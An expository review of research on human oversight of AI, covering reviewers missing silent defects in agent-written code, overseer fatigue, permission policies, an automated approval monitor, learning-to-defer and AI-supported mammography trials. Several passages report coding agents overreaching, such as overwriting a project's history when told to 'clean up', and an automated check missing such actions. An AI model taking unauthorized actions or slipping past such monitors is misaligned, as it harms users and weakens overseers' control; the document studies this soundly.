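Overseers can also fail even when they work hard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but didn't make the tests fail. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

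Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. Very few attempts failed because participants checked nothing. Most often, attempts failed because participants checked something but nothing relevant.

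In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to ask what could go wrong with this particular program.

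Participants seldom realized that they had missed something. In 34 of 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when comparing one person's answers with each other. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking as more thorough on the one they caught. Attempts that fixed the defect averaged 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for the rest, and a larger share of that time passed without typing, presumably because participants were reading or thinking.

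Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed. This is some evidence that overseers need knowledge of the work more than experience with the tool.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a task with failing tests, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came between them, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

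These were short tasks with planted defects, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The overall rate of 39% is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a professional would catch in a large program. The pattern of failure is more likely to apply to professionals, because Dhanorkar and colleagues found them relying on similar signs. The developers they studied took passing tests as proof that code was correct, treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

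Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary shortcuts, since reading everything would cancel the benefit of using an agent. That seems right for a prototype, where a mistake does little harm. In a system that other people depend on, catching mistakes would then depend on the quality of the tests. One developer was willing never to look at the code again if people took full responsibility for tests that captured everything the designer wanted. Tests of that standard would have caught all but a few of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, but somebody would have had to write those tests.

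### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", so careless individuals are only part of the problem. Reliable oversight takes critical judgement, awareness of the situation and skill in the underlying work. People keep these abilities by using them, but an agent takes over the tasks that would give them practice. They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

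Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, and an approval may count as a success. A tired overseer approves plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim. If those approvals enter the training data, the next system may produce more such plans without anyone intending it, making overseers even less likely to read closely.

One objection is that people will adapt to supervising agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan, which the user has to keep in mind. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that explanations help only people who still have the energy and skill to assess them.

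The evidence supports part of this argument. Anthropic's testers became less watchful within a single session, which fits fatigue or habit but can't show whether people lose ability lastingly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than others, although a comparison of 36 people could easily miss an effect. Participants also improved with practice, from fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round to 51% in the second. The training loop remains a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism and related findings on flattery by chatbots, but they don't identify a system in which approvals from tired overseers caused the decline.

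### Which remedies work

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support overseers but test none of them. The experiments give a rough idea of what several of these methods could achieve.

An organization can plant errors to see whether its overseers catch them. This measures oversight directly, unlike approval rates or confidence ratings, and overseers who miss errors can be given a break or retraining. It is less clear whether planting errors also makes people better overseers. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their first three solutions had performed before the second round. They then checked about as often as before but targeted their checks better. One participant said an unexpected failure made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Because everyone saw their results, the improvement could equally have come from practice.

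Planted errors can also make a physician too suspicious. If they raised the share of the AI's mistakes that she corrects from 30% to 50%, the hospital's error rate would fall by two percentage points. But that gain would disappear if she also began to wrongly change another 2.2% of the AI's correct answers. A hospital should therefore plant correct cases that look suspicious as well as wrong ones that look fine. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

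Asking people less often, and only about risky actions, may not cure fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules in advance for which kinds of action an agent could always take, never take, or take only after asking. These rules blocked less overreach than ordinary approval did. They led to fewer prompts about overreaching actions, but people approved more of those that appeared. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, users had personally approved 133.

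Part of the trouble was that people put off deciding. Only 26 of their 140 rules settled anything in advance, and the rest told the agent to ask. For private data, a rule of "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any action the task required. So firm limits work well for categories that contain only things nobody needs, but someone still has to judge each case in categories that mix necessary and harmful actions. The comparison of approval rates has a flaw, because the people most wary of a category could ban it and would then never see the approval prompt.

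There is direct but modest evidence for limiting workload. If breaks fully restored the alertness of Anthropic's testers, they would presumably refuse 17% of dangerous commands, as they did early in a session, rather than 5%. They would still let through five out of six, because fatigue explains only the decline from an already low rate.

Better interfaces can also improve oversight. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys approval designs and finds that most prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that a command to run a setup script looks routine, even though approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. A prompt could instead show which files would change and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, whether the user could undo the action. Even these details may not reveal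 the harm that several individually harmless steps could cause together, so *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes organizing the display around the cumulative consequences of the agent's actions.

An interface can't give supervisors power they lack. Faas and colleagues changed the tutors' interface in six ways during the last weeks of their study. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to work on, which made the task more stimulating, and a way to share cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community they valued. But they remained unsure whether their corrections mattered, and no interface change could have reassured them, because their feedback was not regularly changing the assistant.

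The most promising remedy is to give overseers evidence aimed at a specific defect, since most attempts in *Looks Fine to Me* went wrong at the stage of getting such evidence. An interface could list requirements that the tests don't cover, or offer the charge and the equal refund as a test to run. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest this kind of support but didn't try it. In their experiment, 30 of the 35 attempts that produced revealing evidence led to the defect being recognized. People who are given the evidence may not do as well, because those who devised a good test probably understood the program better to start with.

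### AI that helps the overseer

Evidence of this kind takes skill and time to produce, so developers have turned to AI for it. In an early example, OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers trained language models to critique code for human raters. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. They contributed by filtering the critic's output, which a person can do only if she can tell real bugs from invented ones.

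In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers studied how people check facts in AI-written text with help from an AI assistant. Their aim is *amplified oversight*, which means using AI to help people supervise systems whose work they could not reliably judge unaided. People relied too much on the assistant when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

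If a second AI gives the overseer a verdict, she has to decide whether to believe it, and she may be no better able to judge that AI than the first. If it gives her a source or a failing test, she can examine the evidence and decide for herself. Help is likely to improve her judgement when checking it is easier than finding the same information herself. Otherwise, it mostly shifts her reliance from one system to the other.

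Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests for it, which did not necessarily provide an independent view of where the code might fail. One developer studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the result is correct, but Zöller and colleagues found that language models tend to make similar mistakes.

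Anthropic tried to make its automated check more independent of the agent. The check is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast filter examines each action that the standard rules don't already allow, and a slower stage reviews whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's early tests, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had overreached. With both stages, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of those real cases.

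Those misses come from just 52 actions, so the rate is imprecise. An alert user might have caught them under manual approval, but the automated check let them through without prompting anyone. Anthropic described the change as arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

For typical users, however, the company's later data favor the automated check. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to the check.

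In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A short question about what she meant would draw on knowledge that she has and the machine lacks, whereas a request to approve a line of code requires expertise she may not have.

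Claude Code still stops and asks the user for manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. These requests are rare enough to avoid the fatigue of constant prompts, but the participants who wrote their own permission rules showed that rarity alone doesn't make people answer well. Anthropic has published approval rates for routine prompts, but not for these requests.

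## Sending each case to a person, an AI or both

Claude Code asks the user only after several of its actions have been blocked. This is a crude form of *routing*, in which a rule determines how much human attention each decision gets. A hospital could use routing to let its AI decide the drug orders it seldom gets wrong and send the rest to a physician, who would then spend her time on the orders where she is most likely to improve the decision.

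### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the AI has a probability *p* of being wrong about a particular order, and the physician has a probability *h*. A wrong order causes a loss *L*, and her review costs *c* in the same units. The expected loss is *pL* if the AI decides and *hL* + *c* if she does. The hospital should send her the order when

pL > hL + c, which is the same as p > h + c/L

If an error costs 1,000, a review costs 20 and the physician is wrong 8% of the time, sending her a case has an expected cost of 100, with 80 from errors and 20 from the review. The AI's expected cost reaches 100 when its error probability is 10%, so that is the threshold for sending her the case. At 9%, she is slightly more accurate than the AI, but her extra accuracy saves only 10, which is less than the cost of her review. At 15%, sending her the case saves 50 after subtracting the cost of the review.

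The threshold falls as the cost of an error rises. If an error cost 10,000, the hospital should send her every order the AI has more than an 8.2% chance of getting wrong. If an error cost 200, the threshold would be 18%.

The hospital can also give an order to both. Suppose the physician is wrong only 5% of the time when she also considers the AI's answer, and the longer review adds 30 to the loss. The expected loss is then 80, which is lower than if she handled the order alone, and lower than the AI's whenever *p* is above 8%. The hospital would need evidence for that 5%, since people often reject good advice. But using both can be worthwhile when each has different information. In a synthetic task in *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the correct label depends on two features, one available only to the machine and the other only to the expert. Neither can always find the label alone, so a rule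 that picks one of them loses the information the other has.

### Learning to defer

The hospital doesn't know *p* or *h* for any particular order. In *learning to defer*, developers use past cases to train a model to estimate when a person will do better than the AI. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. A classifier that defers based only on its own uncertainty hands over every case it is unsure about, including those the person is more likely to get wrong. In 2018, Madras and colleagues also took the person's strengths and biases into account.

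The training data consist of cases with the correct answer and the expert's answer. The aim is to minimize the average of

(1 − r) × [AI wrong] + r × [expert wrong]

where *r* is 1 if the system defers to the expert and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The best possible rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right. This is the hospital's rule with free reviews, so it would send the physician orders from 8% upwards instead of 10%.

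Each bracket jumps between 0 and 1, which makes the average hard to minimize by the gradual adjustments that train a neural network. Mozannar and Sontag solved this problem in 2020 by treating "defer" as one more possible answer, so a model that sorts pictures into ten categories gets an eleventh output. Training raises the output for the correct category, and also the "defer" output if the expert labelled that picture correctly. The trained model defers if "defer" scores at least as high as every category. Mozannar and Sontag proved that perfect training on this substitute goal produces the best rule for the original goal.

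### Confidence that doesn't carry over

Routing depends on the AI's confidence being calibrated. If the AI reports a 5% chance of error on a group of orders but gets 14% of them wrong, the hospital will leave those orders to the AI at an expected loss of 140 each, compared with 100 for the physician. No one will check those orders, so the AI's overconfidence may go unnoticed for some time.

Several researchers have developed better-calibrated methods of learning to defer, but a system calibrated on past cases may not stay calibrated on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and had to recalibrate the threshold because the mix of cases differed too much from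 the earlier data.

A software update can change the routing too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares two versions of an AI that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. This was an improvement, but a clinic that sends only top-scoring images to a second radiologist would now be sending a different set of images under the same rule.

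### Tired people and hard cases

The person's error rate also changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose *specificity*, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A rule that assumes a constant error rate would send them the same cases at both times.

Mou and colleagues trained a system that considers the time and whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on photographs with three simulated experts, whose accuracy drifted like that of three real annotators. The system was right up to 3.3 percentage points more often than standard learning to defer. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though with only 200 answers from each, the smallest gain was indistinguishable from zero. The system also did better on chest X-rays, but the simulated radiologist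 in that test tired more sharply than real ones do, because the researchers exaggerated the drift to tell the methods apart.

The system learns how well an expert is performing only from the cases it defers to them. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't observe her recovery after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check whether the expert's performance has changed.

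Deferring cases to a person can itself cause fatigue. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, count the cases a person has already handled in a session. Their simulated expert becomes more accurate while warming up and then less accurate, and the system has to keep the number of deferred cases within set limits. A review therefore takes time and can also make the person less accurate on later cases. In the hospital example, suppose one more review raises the physician's error rate by 0.02 percentage points on each of the 50 orders she has yet to see. That adds 10 to the cost of the review and raises the threshold from 10% to 11%.

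In both sets of simulations, the expert's accuracy didn't depend on the difficulty of the case, so neither tested what happens when people receive only the hard ones. Suppose the physician is wrong on 5% of the easy four-fifths of orders and 20% of the hard fifth, which averages to her 8% error rate. The AI is wrong on 15% of the hard orders. A rule based on her average would send her all of them, since 15% is above the 10% threshold. But her expected loss on a hard order is 220, including 20 for the review, against 150 for the AI. The hospital has to estimate her error rate on the kind of order it plans to send her. That rate may change once she no longer sees easy orders in between or gets out of practice with them.

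### One reader or two

The largest randomized test of routing comes from breast screening, where two radiologists typically read every mammogram in Europe. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or AI-supported screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

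An AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to reveal only at the end of their own reading. They could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, and they always decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The software failed to produce a score for 342 women, whose mammograms went to the usual double reading by default.

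The manufacturer had set the scores so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each one. In the trial only 7.2% scored 10, so fewer women than planned had two readers. The AI flagged the most suspicious 1.2% separately, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false positive, but they recalled only 38.9%. If they had recalled every flagged woman, about 400 more women would have returned for tests, in a trial group with 1,110 recalls in all.

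Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported the final results. Together the two papers give these figures, after the exclusion of 19 women:

| Outcome | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
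| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years. The radiologists may have missed it, or it may have grown since. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive. They were the trial's main outcome because a method that saves work by missing tumours should lead to more of them.

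MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was a 20% higher interval cancer rate, or about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result was narrowly within the margin.

The same interval also includes no difference. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has a headline about fewer missed cancers, and a Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12% reduction clinically relevant. A real reduction of that size would be, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

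The evidence for higher detection is stronger. Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives. The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which is 338 out of 420 for the AI group. The other group had only 355 cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to have cancer. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless chance explains the difference, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years.

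Finding the extra cancers early may have spared these women worse disease later. But some of the cancers might never have caused harm, in which case screening led to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest-grade *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Fewer advanced cancers in the AI group at its next screening would be better evidence of a benefit.

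The number of readings fell by 44.2%, or 48,444. At 30 to 60 seconds per reading, the range given in the Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, this would save roughly 400 to 800 hours. The Norwegian researchers calculated that removing one of the two readers for every mammogram would have only a low to moderate effect on total workload, because radiologists also spend time on patients with symptoms and other work.

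MASAI changed the routing and gave radiologists new information at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled a triage system in which the AI replaced the second reader for some women. In the model, workload fell by 44% and screening missed one cancer that double reading had found. When the researchers used AI as an additional reader in practice, radiologists found more cancers, but workload rose by 6% and recalls by 11.3%. This suggests that in MASAI the routing reduced the workload, while the scores and marks helped radiologists find more cancers.

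The Swedish researchers intended the scores to make radiologists more alert to high-risk images and less likely to recall women over low-risk ones. Detection was 20% higher in the first 80,000 women and 29% higher overall. Hernström and colleagues think the rise could reflect the radiologists' growing skill and trust in the AI. The trial used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists in a country with low recall rates, so results might differ in other programmes.

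In the AI group, a person still read every image. MASAI is therefore evidence for using AI to choose between one reader and two, but it did not test leaving any woman's result to the AI.

### Triage with a safety net

Germany's PRAIM study also kept people reading every image, but it combined triage with a check on their decisions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. The AI, Vara MG, tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious images. A radiologist first read such an image unaided, and if she judged it harmless, the software showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

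Radiologists using the software saw this warning in 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although the second radiologist might have noticed some. They don't yet know how many of the rejected warnings were correct.

The comparison with ordinary double reading is less reliable because the study did not assign women to groups at random. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and an examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used it. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, because it had better tools for suspicious images and cases were easier to discuss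 when everyone had used the same program. This switching made cancers more common in the control group.

Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and changed their analysis plan. They adjusted for which radiologists had read each examination and whether the AI had tagged it normal, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
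|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group's cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher than the comparison group's (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and its recall rate was slightly lower. Before adjustment, its recall rate was about 16% higher. The claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the adjustment being right.

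The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways and got similar answers. They also tested it on a placebo intervention, which should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval for that test ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a bias. PRAIM can't show that the AI caused the higher detection, because radiologists may have chosen their software for reasons that the researchers didn't record. Random assignment would have balanced those reasons between the groups.

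PRAIM also has no figures yet for interval cancers. In the adjusted results, the AI group had about one extra detected cancer per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 was *in situ*. The increase in invasive cancers was too small to distinguish from chance. Needless treatment is therefore a greater worry than in MASAI, where 23 of the 76 extra cancers were *in situ*.

### Leaving the normal images to the AI

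Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower. Radiologists would have done 56.7% fewer readings, but they spent an average of only 39 seconds on a normal-tagged examination, compared with 67 seconds on any other. If those averages held throughout, they would have saved about 43% of their reading time, and the remaining examinations would have been harder and slower to read.

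In the study, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or one in about 7,700. They also recalled 1,905 of these women, about 95 for each cancer found. With two readers each taking 39 seconds per examination, finding one such cancer took roughly 170 hours. Under the hospital's rule, a screening programme should keep reading these images only if it considers finding one cancer worth those hours and about 94 needless recalls. Some programmes may, since missing a cancer can be far worse than a needless recall, but others could find more cancers by using the hours elsewhere.

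That calculation may undervalue human reading. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI software for the final report, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations with the same tag, or about one in 4,300. The "normal" tag may have made people less watchful, a form of automation bias. The numbers are small, and radiologists chose which software to use, so the difference could have another cause. To find out, researchers could hide the tag from a random half of readers and see whether those readers find more of the cancers that the AI missed.

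## AI advice given before a person decides

The "normal" tag in PRAIM was advice that radiologists saw before they read the images and were free to ignore. The software could instead have shown the tag after the reading, or included a probability or a reason with it.

An organization that uses an AI to advise its staff must choose when to show the advice and what to include. Suppose a physician suspects that a patient's hot, swollen knee is infected, while the AI's most probable diagnosis is gout. Her hospital could show her "gout" as soon as she opens the record, or only after she has entered her own diagnosis. It could instead show her only the relevant findings, such as crystals in the joint fluid. If it does show an answer, it could add the AI's confidence, an explanation, or both. An explanation may mention the same crystals, but it supports the answer the AI has already given, whereas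 a list of findings can also include evidence against that answer, such as the fever that points to infection.

### How a recommendation shifts judgement

If a doctor sees the AI's suggestion of "gout" before she starts, her own diagnosis may stay close to it. Psychologists use the term *anchoring* for the way the first answer people see pulls their later judgements towards it. Moving towards good advice is sensible, so a shift alone doesn't prove anchoring. To detect it, researchers have to give people the same advice at different moments and compare the results.

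A recommendation also saves the clinician effort, because she no longer has to think up the possible diagnoses herself. She might use the spare attention to examine the knee more closely, or she might just accept the recommendation.

Advice can also change who seems responsible for a decision. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier natural experiment in American bail courts. Recommendations made judges more willing to be lenient, apart from any information the prediction gave them, because the judges had less to lose from a lenient decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can presumably point to the recommendation.

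Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested how responsibility affected 96 physicians, who each diagnosed ten written cases. The physicians gave a diagnosis, saw one from the language model GPT-5.2, and could revise their own if the two differed. Three of the four groups had first read a statement dividing responsibility between physicians and the AI's developers. The statement gave physicians full responsibility in one group and half in another. Physicians in the third, "dynamic" group saw reminders of responsibility when they and the AI disagreed.

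| Group | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% |

The dynamic group did significantly better than the group with no statement, while the equal group's lower score could be due to chance. Each group had only 24 physicians, and the patients were imaginary, so no physician risked a lawsuit. Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt, so the reminders may have worked simply by making people stop and think.

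The equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses at similar rates, but their final accuracy differed by 22 percentage points. The gap must have come largely from which diagnoses they changed, which the revision rate doesn't measure.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. Both are easiest to measure when people answer both before and after seeing the advice. The last column of this table gives the rates from the four studies in which Campagner and colleagues found that a stronger AI failed to produce complementarity.

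| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 14% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified resistance | 86% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 66% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Justified acceptance | 34% |

The first two rates add up to 100%, as do the last two, because each pair has its own denominator. The over-reliance rate counts only cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong.

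If people see the AI's advice before they decide, researchers have no record of their unaided answers and need a comparison group that gets no advice. Suppose 30 of 100 physicians agree with a wrong diagnosis from the AI. If 20 of 100 would have made the same mistake unaided, the advice accounts for only ten of the 30 errors, and counting all 30 as over-reliance would overstate the AI's influence.

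*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared physicians given error-free advice from a language model with physicians whose advice included errors. All had training in AI, and consulting the model was voluntary. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and the group exposed to errors scored 14 percentage points lower. This difference is the effect of replacing some good advice with bad, not of "AI exposure" as the newsletter says, because both groups had AI. It combines the harm of being misled with the loss of help the physicians would otherwise have had, so it overstates over-reliance if the good advice was useful.

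### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists read some cases from the X-ray alone and others with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. They gave a probability for each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those specialists.

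The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their own probability estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

Average accuracy stayed flat because two opposite effects offset each other. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when the prediction fell in the middle of the range. Accuracy rose among radiologists who would have been unsure without the AI and fell among those who would have confidently ruled out the abnormality.

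Someone who handled probabilities perfectly could not lose on average from extra information, since she could always give it no weight. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model to their answers:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(own odds)

The odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the AI's output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. For a perfect reasoner, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the ratio allows for what she has already learned from the X-ray. The radiologists instead gave the AI too little weight compared with their own view, so *b* was smaller than *d*. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although the AI had read the same X-ray.

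An invented case shows how an uncertain prediction can do harm. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and the AI gives this patient a 40% chance. Its output raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 6. The radiologist has already noticed the faint shadow that led the AI to its estimate, and with the patient's history in mind she puts the chance at 20% before seeing the prediction. Suppose the correct figure, given everything she and the AI know, is 25%. If she treats the prediction as independent of her own evidence and gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies her odds by the square root of 6 and arrives at 38%, which is further from the correct figure than her original estimate.

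If she had given the AI's advice full weight, she would have arrived at 60%, so her distrust of the AI limited her error. A hospital that taught radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, could make such cases worse. General instruction may not be enough either, since the radiologists had studied the AI's record, seen its output for 50 example patients and passed a comprehension test before the experiment began.

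On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85, and statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' unaided answers raised the score to 0.88. But the radiologists were bad at combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment, so Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. That result applies to a 2019 image classifier that did not use the patient's history. Radiologists might have less to add to a system that did.

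### Child-protection workers given a risk score

Advice that didn't try to answer the workers' question seems to have worked better in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met to decide which reported families to investigate, and chose about 30% of them. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned which households, with 4,681 children in total, would have a risk score available to the team.

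The score, from 1 to 20, predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not factor in the new allegation. Teams heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. They knew what kind of data went into it, but the screen didn't show why a particular child's score was high or low. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

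Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was barely statistically significant. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. They found no significant change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

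The teams investigated about as many families as before and did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so they were not simply following the score. Investigators had often visited the high-scoring families recently, and another visit might add little. The teams' notes suggest that they paid more attention to family structure and to what had changed since earlier reports. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, which left them freer to consider the new allegation in light of that history.

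The score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children, while teams with the score investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

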